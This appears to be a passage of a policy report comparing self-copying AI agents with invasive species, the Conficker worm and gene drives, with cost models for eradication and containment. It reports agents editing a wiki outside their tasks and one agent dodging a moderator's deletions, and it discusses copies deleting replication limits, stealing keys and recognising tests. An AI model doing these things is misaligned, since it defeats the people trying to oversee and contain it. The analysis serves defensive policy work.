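A country can avoid the problem by keeping a species out. In *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure*, Leung, Lodge and colleagues (2002) modelled the zebra mussel, a small shellfish that has spread through North American lakes. They calculated that society could benefit from spending up to $324,000 a year to keep the mussel out of a single lake with a power plant. In 2001 the US Fish and Wildlife Service spent $825,000 on managing all aquatic invaders in all US lakes, enough to cover about two and a half lakes at that rate. The figure would not apply to every lake, because an invasion would cause more damage at a lake with a power plant than at most others.

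*Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide* (Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues, 2022) adds up costs recorded since 1960. Reliable records show $1,131 billion of damage and $95 billion of management spending. Only $2.8 billion of that spending came before an invasion, on measures such as border inspections, while $72.7 billion came afterwards. For the average species in a given country, the first recorded management came about 11 years after the first recorded damage.

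The gap in spending doesn't by itself show that countries spend too little on prevention. As Cuthbert and colleagues acknowledge, prevention may be cheap, since inspectors can look for one more species at little extra cost. Only 24 countries reported any spending on prevention, so much of it is probably missing from the records. To set a budget, a country needs to know how much damage the next dollar would prevent, and totals don't measure that.

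The team also estimated that management delays had cost the world about $1.2 trillion. That figure comes from a model fitted to worldwide totals, not from a comparison of prompt and slow responses. When the team compared countries and decades statistically, the time since management began was not significantly related to damage. The team used the model to estimate a benefit of $53.50 per dollar spent on management, but the model's totals imply a lower average of about $23. In those totals, management cost $158 billion and reduced damage from $4,873 billion to $1,291 billion.

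Individual cases can look much better. New Zealand removed a colony of red imported fire ants near Auckland airport for about 1.4 million New Zealand dollars, when the ants could have cost at least 318 million a year if they had established themselves. That is a return of more than 200 to 1 for each year of full damage avoided. But it assumes the colony would otherwise have spread across the country, and many small colonies die out untreated. If this one had a 10% chance of spreading, the expected return would still be about 23 to 1.

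### The invasion curve

Government agencies often summarise this reasoning in a graph called the invasion curve. It plots the infested area against time as an S-shaped curve, divided into stages of prevention, eradication, containment and the protection of valuable sites. A widely copied version from the government of Victoria, in Australia, gives a return for each dollar spent of $100 for prevention, $25 for eradication, $5 to $10 for containment, and $1 to $5 for protecting sites. It labels these figures as indicative only.

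The order of the stages has better support than the ratios. *Invasive Insect Species* reports that economic analyses generally find it cheaper to prevent or contain an invasion than to reduce the damage later. The 2023 IPBES assessment also ranks prevention and preparedness as the most cost-effective options. However, a single ratio for eradication can't be right for both a half-hectare patch, where success is likely, and a 500-hectare one, where most attempts fail.

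The ratio for prevention also depends on the base rate, the share of stopped species that would have done harm. If a border check stops ten species and only one would have done harm, its whole return comes from that one. If only 1 in 100 would have done harm, the check is worth a tenth as much per species stopped. The ratios are also averages, and the first inspector at a busy port probably prevents more damage than the hundredth. An agency that used 100 to 1 to justify every new prevention programme would therefore overspend on some of them.

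### Working out the limit

A better guide is to compare what eradication would cost with what it would save. Suppose containment and the remaining damage cost $2 million a year indefinitely. At 4% interest, a fund of $50 million would pay for that, since 4% of $50 million is $2 million. Eradication that was certain to work would therefore be worth up to $50 million. With an 80% chance of success it is worth up to $40 million, and with a 20% chance up to $10 million. In general, the limit is

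p × C / i,

where p is the chance of success, C the yearly cost of living with the population, and i the interest rate.

The limit falls if the campaign is slow. If it takes ten years and the $2 million a year continues in the meantime, success is worth only about $34 million today, so an 80% chance justifies $27 million. The limit also falls if the species can return. With a 5% chance of return each year, the expected savings are worth only C / (i + 0.05) today, or about $22 million, so an 80% chance of success justifies less than $18 million. A country should also subtract the cost of any extra border checks needed to keep the species out.

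Delay makes an eradication campaign more expensive and less likely to succeed. The next table uses invented numbers for a population whose area triples every three years, and assumes that costs rise in proportion to area. It leaves out the damage the population does before the campaign starts.

| Start of campaign | Cost | Chance of success | Most it is worth | Expected gain or loss | Return per dollar |
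|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $5 million | 80% | $40 million | +$35 million | 8 |
| In 3 years | $15 million | 50% | $25 million | +$10 million | 1.7 |
| In 6 years | $45 million | 20% | $10 million | −$35 million | 0.2 |

Eradicating the same species goes from an excellent investment to a bad one in six years, so a fixed return of 25 to 1 would be a poor guide in any of the three rows. An AI agent population that doubled every three days would grow by the same factor of nine in less than ten days.

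The drawback of acting early is that nobody yet knows whether the species will do harm. Suppose one in four such populations would turn out harmful, and harmless ones cost nothing to live with. Eradicating every population now gains an average of $5 million per population, because the expected saving is $10 million and the cost is $5 million. Waiting three years and then treating only the harmful ones gains an average of $2.5 million. If only one in ten is harmful, acting now loses an average of $1 million, while waiting gains $1 million. With these numbers, eradicating every population now is better than waiting if more than one in six is harmful.

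An AI agent that is already copying itself without permission is probably far more likely to be harmful than an ordinary one. Removing it early may also take very little effort, sometimes no more than closing an account.

### Conficker

The best precedent for eradicating self-spreading software is probably the campaign against Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers from November 2008. It used a flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but about a third of machines still didn't have the patch in January 2009. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) covers the following six years.

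Infected machines checked 250 internet domains each day for new instructions. The worm's authors could take control by registering any one of them, so defenders had to block them all. In early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group. The group worked out which domains the worm would try, seized or blocked them in advance, and pointed many of them at servers that recorded each infected machine that connected.

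This mostly worked. Small errors on two occasions in March 2009 let the attackers reach some of the machines and install a new version, which chose from 50,000 domains a day and could also pass updates directly between machines. In April the attackers used it to sell fake antivirus software, which nearly a million people bought. After that they largely lost control of the network and abandoned it. In 2011 police in several countries arrested people over the fake antivirus scheme, which had taken in $72 million.

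The worm itself survived. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* put the number of infected machines at more than six million in the spring of 2010. In the typical country, infections peaked around the end of that year, almost two years after the Working Group formed, because the worm could keep spreading without commands from its authors. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected.

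In the median country, the infected population shrank by 37% a year. At that rate, six million infections would take about 33 years to fall to one. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than use of the old Windows versions the worm could infect, so owners of infected machines seem to have replaced them later than other people did. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon infected again.

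Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that those countries did better than others. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous, even though cleaning the machines would have had other benefits. Between 6% and 15% of the internet addresses recorded for GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious network of hijacked computers, also appeared in the Conficker records, depending on the method of counting.

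The response met only some of the conditions for eradication. The Working Group could find most infected machines because they called in every day. But it couldn't make anyone clean them, and cleaned machines could catch the worm again if their owners didn't install the patch. The campaign ended up as containment, which removed most of the harm at a modest continuing cost and left the number of infected machines to fall as people replaced old computers.

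### Applying the conditions to AI agents

How well a population of agents meets the conditions depends mainly on where its models run.

| Condition | Agents using a hosted model | Open-weight agents on rented servers | Open-weight agents on home devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal outpaces growth | Likely, since the provider can refuse requests at once | Possible if hosting companies act within days | Unlikely at anything like Conficker's pace |
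| Every copy can be reached | Yes, unless agents switch models | Only at companies that cooperate | Only through owners, manufacturers and internet providers |
| Survivors can be found | Mostly, from the provider's records | Partly, from bills and traffic | Often not |
| Return can be prevented | Partly | No, if anyone keeps the files | No, while the devices stay vulnerable |

Agents that use a hosted model are the easiest to eradicate because the company that runs the model can stop them all in one place. But the company may struggle to tell them apart from legitimate customers. If 1,000 agents use credentials stolen from 1,000 honest businesses, closing the accounts would also disrupt those businesses. The provider could require new credentials instead, but that would give the agents time to move. An agent that keeps its instructions in text files could switch to an open-weight model before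 the provider acted. Providers would therefore do better to cut off all the copies at once, because closing accounts one by one would warn the remaining copies.

A campaign against an open-weight agent might shut down every running copy and still leave the model and harness on thousands of disks. Someone could start the population again the next day. The stored files resemble seeds in the soil, except that they don't lose viability with age. In the earlier example, an 80% chance of eradication would be worth $40 million if the population could never return, but only about $3 million if the chance of return were 50% a year.

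Removing a model from public download sites could still help against some AI worms. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm might download its model again from a public site instead of carrying the weights. Such a worm would depend on the site much as Conficker depended on its domains, and the site's owner could refuse the downloads. A worm that carried its own model would be unaffected.

Home devices are the hardest case. If the number of infected devices doubles every three days, defenders would have to clear about 21% of them each day to stop the total from growing. Conficker infections fell by 37% a year, or only about 0.13% a day, which is roughly 160 times slower. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people had little reason to hurry once Conficker seemed harmless, and the measured decline is net of any new infections, but even a response 20 times faster would not be enough.

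Defenders might also struggle to count the infected devices. The Working Group could detect Conficker's machines because they contacted domains it controlled, whereas the Toronto worm had no central server for its copies to contact. Counting was difficult even with Conficker's unusually good records, because internet providers change their customers' addresses, so one machine can appear under many. The records contain about 178 million different addresses a year, far more than the number of infected machines. Security experts told Live Science that moving a large model across a monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic, so copies might be easier to find inside companies.

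Patching would probably also do less against an adaptive worm like Toronto's than it did against WannaCry, which disrupted critical infrastructure in 150 countries in 2017 by exploiting a single flaw. The Toronto team draws this contrast on its website, CleverHans. To meet the condition that the worm can't return, a defender would have to fix most of a machine's weaknesses or take the machine off the network.

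Defenders have some advantages over weed crews. They can install an update on millions of machines in a day and test computers remotely for a known infection. Asghari and colleagues consider automatic updates and automatic removal tools among the strongest measures available. For cheap devices, both would depend on continued support from the manufacturers.

### Who pays and who can act

The people who would pay for eradication often aren't the ones who would benefit. An internet provider that helps a customer clean an infected TV box pays for the support call, but most of the benefit goes to the strangers the box would have attacked. This is probably why the response to the Conficker worm was weakest at cleaning infected computers, which the Conficker Working Group called its main failure.

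The same difficulty arises between countries. Suppose the $50 million cost of living with a population falls equally on five countries, and a joint campaign with an 80% chance of success would cost $30 million. The campaign is worth up to $40 million to the five together, but only $8 million to each, so none would pay for it alone. If four countries share the bill and the fifth does not take part, the population may survive there and spread back to the others.

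Countries rarely act together against invasive species. In the records that Cuthbert and colleagues analysed, only 9% of post-invasion spending and less than 1% of prevention spending took place at a scale larger than one country. North America and Oceania accounted for 84% of all management spending. The poorest regions tended to spend least on prevention relative to later control, so a plan that relied on every country to fund its own efforts would probably leave gaps.

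The response to Conficker shows that fast international action is possible when a few organisations control something the software needs. The expanded version of the worm used addresses under more than a hundred top-level domains, such as .com and the national codes, and the Working Group got the bodies that run them to cooperate without waiting for a treaty. For agents, the counterparts would be model providers, large hosting companies, payment services and sites that distribute models. Cleaning private devices is different because it involves millions of owners under different laws, and changing what is on a device usually requires permission.

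A fund agreed in advance would shorten the argument about money, and delay matters if the population of agents doubles every few days. Governments could collect it from developers of capable agents and makers of connected devices, much as Stone and Stone propose to collect a removal fee for each robot. The fund would need to pay internet providers for each customer they helped, since providers otherwise have a reason to ignore infections that don't hurt them. It would also need to keep paying after the first alarm, because Conficker's long decline began only after most people had lost interest.

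### When containment is the better plan

Containment makes more sense than eradication when a campaign would fail one of the four conditions and money can't fix the problem. For an open-weight agent that anyone can restart, defenders could focus on limiting what the copies can do, for example by blocking them from payment services and rented servers and by protecting hospitals and power companies first. This is like protecting a lake that has a power plant instead of trying to clear mussels from a whole river system.

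The choice also depends on whether the population's yearly cost will rise or fall. If it changes by a fraction g each year, the fund needed to live with it becomes

C / (i − g), as long as g is less than i.

If C is $2 million a year and interest is 4%, paying a steady cost forever takes a fund of $50 million. If the cost falls by 37% a year, as the number of Conficker infections did, a fund of about $4.9 million is enough, and an eradication that cost more than that would waste money. If the cost rises by 2% a year, the fund must be $100 million. If it rises by 4% or more a year indefinitely, no fund would be large enough, although in practice the damage would eventually reach a limit.

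Agents could fall into either group. A worm that can't change will infect fewer devices as people patch and replace them. A population that finds new flaws and leaves notes for later copies could become more expensive to contain each year, even if it didn't grow. A single lapse in containment could then release a population that had improved in the meantime, which is rarely a risk with weeds. The two errors in March 2009 gave the people behind Conficker enough access to make the worm harder to block.

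Even when containment is expensive, eradication may not be worth attempting if it is unlikely to succeed. If living with the population would cost $100 million and the chance of eradicating it is 2%, the attempt is worth only $2 million. Defenders might then get more from slowing the growth or improving detection until the chance rises. They could also eradicate the agents from one company or country and keep them from returning, as New Zealand did with fire ants that remained widespread elsewhere.

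## What has been learned from organisms released in order to spread?

People release some organisms so that they will spread, unlike zebra mussels and fire ants, which reached new countries by accident. An insect that eats a weed is most useful if it breeds and follows the weed across the country by itself. Geneticists are also developing mosquitoes that could carry a new trait through a whole wild population. Such releases are more like the authorised release of a self-propagating AI agent than accidental invasions are, because someone chooses the organism, can test it first and usually has to ask permission.

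### Weed-eating insects

Biologists who want to control a weed often collect insects that attack it in its native range, take them into quarantine and test what else they eat. They usually start with the weed's closest relatives, since an insect that lives on one plant is most likely to accept a similar one, and then try more distant relatives and crops. In some trials the insect must eat the one plant it is given or starve, while in others it can choose. The biologists record whether it feeds, lays eggs and produces young that survive. Officials then decide whether to allow its release.

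*What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) reviewed 512 agents, mostly insects, released against weeds by May 2012. The table shows the worst effect recorded on plants other than the target.

| Worst recorded effect on other plants | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 91.6% |
| Minimal: occasional feeding | 33 | 6.4% |
| Minor: damage, but the plants recovered | 6 | 1.2% |
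| Moderate or worse: whole plant populations affected | 4 | 0.8% |

An unintended effect of any size occurred with 8.4% of agents, and a moderate or worse one with 0.8%. In Jeschke and Pyšek's pooled tests, an average of about 16% of introduced species did significant damage. Testing probably explains part of the gap, but specialised insects were also safer to begin with.

The 0.8% rests on only four cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%. The total also includes agents that died out after release. Suckling and Sforza quote an older estimate that 61% established themselves, which would put the rate among those at about 1.3%. Most programmes did little to look for damage afterwards. Suckling and Sforza think someone would probably have noticed a plant population in decline, but this seems more likely for a large cactus than for an obscure herb.

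The worst cases were mostly predictable. North American officials released a thistle weevil in 1969 after tests showed that it was safe for crops. Those tests were too narrow, because the weevil also attacked native thistles, which few people valued at the time, and at least one of those species declined. The cactus moth, which had cleared weedy cacti in Australia, was released in the 1950s on the Caribbean islands of Nevis and St Kitts, where people then regarded native cacti as weeds. It later reached Florida, where it threatens one of North America's rarest plants.

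Feeding trials can miss other risks too. New Zealand tested one population of a moth that attacks gorse, but released a mixture of two populations with different diets. In North America, flies introduced to control knapweed became food for deer mice, whose numbers rose. Trials can also be too strict. Caged insects often eat plants they would ignore outdoors, so some safe and useful insects have probably never left quarantine.

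The cane toad was released without comparable testing. In 1935 Queensland's sugar researchers imported about 100 toads from Hawaii, bred them and released the young to eat beetles damaging the cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and spread across much of northern and eastern Australia. A feeding trial would have shown that they eat almost any small animal, which would be reason enough to reject them today. But it would not have revealed the danger of their poison, which kills native predators that try to eat them and has probably done most of the harm.

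A test for AI agents could follow the same order as the plant trials, starting with the systems that most resemble the agent's assigned target because they run the same software or accept the same passwords. Testers could put copies of these systems within the agent's reach, leave them out of its instructions, and record whether it entered them and whether anything it installed there kept running. They could then add less similar systems, such as a public website. Nobody had assigned OpenAI's agents to work on the German wiki they edited, so a test limited to their assigned tasks would probably not have included a site like it.

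But an agent built on a general-purpose model is more like the toad than the weevil. Most plant-eating insects feed on only a few plant families, whereas an agent can learn to attack an unfamiliar system by reading about its flaws, as the Toronto worm did. It may also leave the extra systems alone because it recognises the test. A good result would therefore be weak evidence about systems the testers had not included.

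### How a gene drive spreads

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that reaches more offspring than ordinary inheritance allows. An animal normally has two versions of a gene, one from each parent, and passes each to half its young. The most common laboratory design carries the instructions for CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. If an animal inherits the drive from one parent, CRISPR cuts the ordinary version from the other. The cell often repairs the break by copying the drive into the gap. The animal then passes the drive to most of its young, and the process repeats in them.

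Sometimes the cell rejoins the cut ends. This usually leaves a small mutation that prevents the tool from recognising the sequence, so that version of the gene becomes resistant to the drive.

Let P be the chance that the cell copies the drive, and let f be the number of young that a carrier leaves compared with an ordinary animal. A rare drive tends to increase if

f(1 + P) > 1.

If P is 0.5 and carriers leave 10% fewer young, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35, so the drive becomes about 35% more common each generation while it is rare. It could still spread if carriers left almost a third fewer young. A drive can therefore spread through a population while harming the animals that carry it. Similarly, a self-copying instruction could spread among AI agents without being useful to their owners.

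Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, simulated what would happen if a few animals with a drive escaped. In a population of 500, with the values of P and f used above, releasing ten animals nearly guaranteed that the drive would take hold. Resistance, which some biologists had suggested would stop the spread, kept the drive from reaching every animal, but only after it had become common. In simulations of five linked populations, an average of one migrant every two generations made the drive almost certain to reach another population.

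Mosquitoes lay many eggs at once, which makes the outcome depend more on luck. The team estimated that about seven malaria mosquitoes are equivalent to one animal in the basic model, so the ten animals correspond to about 70 mosquitoes. The simulations covered only drives that alter a population. A drive designed to shrink one might die out with its hosts before any of them migrated. The model also left out local ecology, and laboratory animals may do badly in the wild. Still, the results give a good reason not to assume that a small release will stay small. Noble and colleagues concluded that drives of this kind are best suited to purposes such as malaria control, where the aim is to reach every wild population of the species.

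### Drives that need large numbers, and drives that fade

Geneticists have designed other gene drives that should stay local or disappear. The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) describes the main types, and the last column of the table below adds a rough counterpart for AI agents.

| Design | What it takes to start | What happens when releases stop | Counterpart among agents |
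|---|---|---|---|
| Low-threshold drive | A few individuals | It keeps spreading | An agent that can propagate alone |
| High-threshold drive | A large share of the local population | It persists locally | Agents that grow in number only if enough of them cooperate |
| Self-limiting design | Large or repeated releases | It fades | An agent whose copies need something that only its owner can supply |

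In one high-threshold design, the offspring of a modified and an ordinary mosquito do badly. When modified mosquitoes are rare, they mostly mate with ordinary ones, so their line dies out. To spread, they would likely have to make up at least 25% of the population, which means adding about 333 modified mosquitoes to a wild population of 1,000. If ten of them flew to a neighbouring population of 1,000, they would make up about 1% of it and would probably leave no lasting trace. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*, modelled another family of drives that thresholds could confine in a similar way.

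A daisy drive is designed to fade. Its DNA is split into a chain of separate pieces. The first makes the cell copy the second, and the second makes it copy the third. No piece makes the cell copy the first, so the first becomes rarer if its carriers leave fewer offspring. Once it is gone, the second piece loses its advantage and declines too, followed by the third, so the drive stops without needing a counter. This limit would fail if a rare rearrangement of the DNA allowed the first piece to be copied as well.

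A developer could limit an AI agent in either way. The simpler method is a written rule, such as "make no more than three generations of copies", which each copy inherits. But a copy could lose the rule through an error, or delete it because it interfered with a task. Suppose this happens to one copy in 1,000. If each agent makes ten copies, three generations produce 1,110 copies, and the chance that at least one loses the rule is 1 − 0.999¹¹¹⁰, or about 67%. That copy's descendants could keep multiplying after the rest had stopped.

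Errors often limit the spread of a gene drive, because a mutation where the tool cuts usually makes the gene resistant. A developer could get some of the same protection by building the agent so that it can't run without its limit. For example, each copy might need a new key every day, which only the owner's server can issue. A copy that deleted the limit from its files would still stop when its key expired.

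An agent could defeat this limit by stealing keys or replacing the part that needs them. If the key gave access to a hosted model, a copy could switch to an open-weight model, although it might then be less capable. If the whole agent is open-weight, anyone who downloads it can remove the check. Limits on copying are therefore much stronger when copies lack a part that the agent can't make, steal or replace, but it isn't clear that any such part exists for a very capable agent.

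### Two barriers in the laboratory

Gene-drive researchers also try to keep their organisms from escaping. In 2015 Omar Akbari and colleagues recommended that every laboratory experiment with a drive use at least two stringent forms of confinement. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, a working group's 2018 report on malaria control, notes that one of the two could be working outside the species' habitat. Other forms include locked rooms, strains that can't breed with wild animals, and drives that don't work in the wild.

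Imperial College London used two safeguards to keep its gene-drive mosquitoes from spreading. *A CRISPR-Cas9 Gene Drive System Targeting Female Reproduction in the Malaria Mosquito* reports that at least six doors separated the mosquitoes from the outside, and that London's climate would have prevented a tropical species from establishing itself if any had escaped. Researchers at Cornell University kept their fruit flies in a secure laboratory and used a drive that could cut only a gene that wild flies lack, according to *Fitness effects of CRISPR endonucleases in Drosophila melanogaster populations*. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* describes another method, which is to separate the cutting tool from the guide that directs it, so that the drive copies only one of them.

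Two barriers help most when they fail for different reasons. London's weather, for example, can still contain an organism if someone forgets to lock a door. If each barrier has a 1% chance of failing during a project and the failures are independent, both will fail in about one project in 10,000. If a single mistake can open both, the chance that both fail could be close to 1%.

Many barriers for AI agents lack this independence. In the January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, telling the model that it had no internet access was no barrier, because the connection worked. A better second barrier would be to keep a test agent's model on a separate server, so that an escaped copy of the agent has no model to run on. Testers could also give an agent attack tools that work only on flaws planted in the test network, just as the Cornell drive works only on a planted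 gene. A capable agent could get around these barriers by finding another model or writing new tools, so they suit weaker agents best.

### Testing in stages

WHO recommends testing modified mosquitoes in four phases. Researchers begin in laboratories and indoor cages, then move to large outdoor cages or isolated sites, and then make a series of larger open releases to measure the effect on disease. The fourth phase is continued monitoring if a country adopts the mosquitoes. Before each phase, researchers should decide which results would justify continuing and which would stop the programme. During the third phase, an independent board reviews the data and can recommend stopping early.

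Testing in phases works well for designs that fade, because ending the releases also ends most of the effect. The phases are harder to separate for low-threshold drives, because the drive may establish itself if a few mosquitoes escape from an outdoor cage in a place where the species lives. WHO therefore advises regulators to treat such a cage as the first stage of release, so the decisive step is leaving the indoor laboratory. It adds that researchers may not want to end a trial early without a specific reason, because they would miss the long-term effects of mosquitoes that are already loose.

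For that reason, WHO suggests considering a self-limiting version first. Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* describes such a plan. Field trials, which could begin in early 2027, would start with mosquitoes that carry an antimalarial trait but no drive, and the team would add the drive only if the trait proved safe and effective. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* reports laboratory work with such a trait. Tanzanian scientists hope to run Africa's first trial of a gene-drive mosquito by 2029, according to Nation.Africa's *'Gene drive mosquitoes' set for 2029 release to fight malaria*.

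*Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives* reported that no one had tested an engineered gene drive in the open by 2022. In August 2026, Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* reported that gene drives were still being tested in containment and that none had been released in Africa. So the evidence for the phased approach comes from releases of organisms whose modifications fade over time, and not from gene drives, for which the approach is hardest to follow.

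A developer could test an agent's usefulness in the same order. It would first release a version that does the whole job but needs a person to approve each copy. It would let the agent copy itself without approval only if that version proved safe and the extra freedom would bring a real benefit. For many tasks, the first version might be good enough. The developer would also need to raise the number of agents gradually, as a separate precaution.

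A stopping rule for software can fail in several ways. Ending a trial prevents new releases but doesn't remove copies that have already left the owner's accounts. Publishing an open-weight model skips the stages. A company may also ignore its own rule if a competitor is about to release a similar agent, which is a good reason to give the decision to someone outside the company.

If a release goes wrong, the remedy may be another release. *Reflection on the Challenges, Accomplishments, and New Frontiers of Gene Drives* lists proposals for a second drive that would overwrite the first or make a population immune to it. Researchers have neutralised drives in laboratory fruit flies, but WHO says that the options for dealing with harm from a self-sustaining drive are still limited. Biologists are also looking for an insect to control the cactus moth, but releasing one could put native moths at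 risk. An early software example is Welchia, a worm released in 2003 to remove another worm, Blaster, and install the missing patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself.

### Consent from places a release may reach

A self-sustaining gene drive is unlikely to stay in the country that approves it. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) called for international discussion of such drives after reports that New Zealand was considering them against rats, possums and stoats. Possums are pests in New Zealand but native to Australia, so a single stowaway could carry a drive to a country that wants to keep them. The cactus moth, which was not genetically engineered, has already spread to countries that did not want it.

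Approval still comes mainly from national authorities. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* explains that developers in Africa would apply to national regulators after discussing their plan with affected communities and funders. WHO recommends that countries also notify their neighbours, and reach a regional agreement if the mosquitoes could cross borders on their own. Researchers cannot ask every household a mosquito might visit for consent, so WHO distinguishes individual consent, which researchers need when they collect people's medical data, from a community's agreement to host a trial.

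A government can also withdraw its consent after a release. Think Global Health reports that in August 2025 Burkina Faso ordered the research group Target Malaria to suspend its activities after a small release of mosquitoes, although the group had biosafety, environmental and local community approval. The mosquitoes carried no gene drive, so the modification should die out without further releases. If they had carried a low-threshold drive, the government could still have stopped the project, but it might not have been able to stop the modification from spreading.

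For AI agents, hosting companies and network operators could give permission on behalf of their customers, much as a community does for its residents. A developer could restrict an agent to companies that had agreed, publish a way to recognise it, and promise to remove it on request. This would be fairly easy to arrange on rented servers. No one could give permission for millions of television boxes in private homes, and an agent that had reached them would already be outside the agreement. A hosting company that changed its mind could ban an agent within minutes, but the ban would work only on copies the company could recognise.

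## Where does the comparison fail?

AI agents differ from animals and plants in at least six ways that matter when deciding whether to release them. Some make agents more dangerous than a foreign species, and others make them safer.

| How agents differ | Lesson this weakens | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| They can plan around a response | Success rates of past eradication campaigns | Mostly higher |
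| Improvements and patches can reach many copies at once | Local populations adapt separately | Higher or lower, depending on who acts first |
| Hardware and electricity limit them more than distance or climate | Climate matching, border checks, clearing islands | Higher across borders, lower where suitable machines are scarce |
| Their makers can inspect, retrain and sometimes withdraw them | A release can't be undone | Lower for hosted models |
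| Their capabilities change within months | Base rates and past records | Probably higher |
| Many do work that people want to continue | The value of eradication | Higher, because people resist removal |

### Planning around a response

Weeds and insects become resistant to control only as the susceptible ones die, but an agent can change its behaviour while the response is still under way. On DseWiki, the German website that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, the moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order. According to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), one agent noticed the order and left a note directing others to a backup page. The backup's name began with three Zs, so it would be among the last pages deleted.

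This was a simple trick, and OpenAI could still have shut the agents down. But it shows why the success rates of campaigns against weeds and insects may overstate how well similar campaigns would work against agents. A crew that finds 40% of the weeds this year will probably find a similar share next year if the weeds are equally common. If agents work out how defenders found earlier copies, they may be harder to find in the next round, so the first attempt matters more.

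The ability to follow a plan also helps defenders, because an agent can understand and obey an order to stop, which a rabbit cannot. But it may disobey a real order, even if it obeyed one in a drill.

### Improvements and patches

Copies of an agent can share a discovery only if they have some way to communicate. A copy on a hijacked television box that has lost contact with the others, for example, can't learn from them. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* therefore goes too far in claiming that if one AI found a way to escape human control, every other AI could learn it immediately. It also goes too far in claiming that nothing like this happens in nature, since bacteria can copy resistance genes from quite different bacteria, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out.

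If agents can communicate, a discovery can spread between them in seconds, and the copies that receive it can use it immediately. A wildlife manager who hears about resistant rabbits in another state usually has years to prepare, but a hosting company might have less than an hour after agents find a way past a competitor's checks.

Defenders can move as fast as the agents if they control the machines. A company that hosts a model can change it for every customer at once. A software maker can publish a fix within a day, but many owners won't install it, as happened with the Conficker worm. If two million devices share a flaw and 70% of them get the fix within a week, 600,000 remain open to attack. Defenders therefore have the advantage in speed inside a company or data centre, but the agents probably have it on home devices.

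### Hardware instead of climate

Climate is one of the best predictors of where a species can live, and the Australian weed questionnaire assigns up to four points for it, but climate has almost no bearing on where an agent can run. Borders and oceans also offer little protection against agents. Campaigns to remove introduced vertebrates from islands usually succeed because the sea keeps the animals from returning. For agents, the nearest equivalent of such an island is a network with no connection to the internet.

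Hardware limits the spread of AI agents more firmly than food or habitat limits an invasive species. The Kimwolf network of hijacked devices has room for about 133,000 copies of a small model. A population that started with one copy and doubled every three days would fill it in about 51 days and then have to find other machines. Rabbits also run out of grass, but people can't remove the grass the way they can switch off machines. Defenders can also list the types of machine that can run a particular model more precisely than an ecologist can map suitable habitat.

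However, the limit changes as models improve. If a later model with the same abilities needed five television boxes per copy instead of 15, the same network could hold 400,000 copies.

HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert resources people need to survive, because AI depends on some of the same resources. That would take a far larger population than the one on the hijacked devices, whose combined output would match only about 40 data-centre chips. A population that small could still do a lot of damage by stealing money or passwords.

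### Inspection, retraining and withdrawal

A developer can test a hosted model repeatedly from the same starting point, read the records of what it did, retrain it and replace the version that customers use. Nobody could have tested Austin's rabbits this way or altered the ones already in the fields. The lesson that a release is permanent is therefore too pessimistic for hosted models. A developer could reasonably approve a hosted agent at a level of risk that would be too high for introducing a new species of rabbit.

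The lesson from invasive species applies fully to open-weight and stolen models, so whether a company can actually withdraw a model depends partly on how well it guards its weights.

### Rates that go out of date

A count of plant invasions from the 1990s is still useful because the plants have changed little since then. Even the tens rule, despite its faults, described something that stayed the same long enough to measure. AI agents change faster, and the best result for an Anthropic model on Palisade's replication test rose from 6% to 81% within a year.

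Agents change quickly, which makes it hard to collect enough evidence about them. At one release a week, it would take almost six years to observe the 300 harmless releases needed to show that the rate of harm is below 1%, and by then the early releases would be poor evidence about current agents. If a regulator counted only the last six months, 26 harmless releases would rule out only rates of harm above about 11%.

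Defences also improve, partly with the help of AI, so an old rate could be too high as well as too low. It is probably too low when a new model can do something that no earlier model could, because nobody has had time to prepare for it. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing each new model for abilities that lead to spread, such as setting up a copy of itself without help.

### Agents that people want to keep

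A company might depend on the agents it would have to shut down, whereas nobody needed the zebra mussels in a power plant's pipes. This dependence lowers the amount worth spending on eradication. In the earlier example, it was worth spending up to $50 million to eradicate a population that cost $2 million a year, if eradication was certain to succeed. If the agents also did work worth $1.5 million a year that nothing else could replace, the net cost would be $500,000 a year and the limit would fall to $12.5 million. The people who benefit from the work may not be the ones who suffer the damage, so they would probably disagree about whether to spend even that much.

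Ranchers value some pasture grasses that park managers try to remove. This kind of conflict could become more severe with AI because people may come to depend on it. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes today's language models as systems that persist and improve through retraining without reproducing, and considers how people's success could become increasingly tied to such systems. Removing a harmful agent would then become harder each year even if it never spread.

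### Judging a species by its origin

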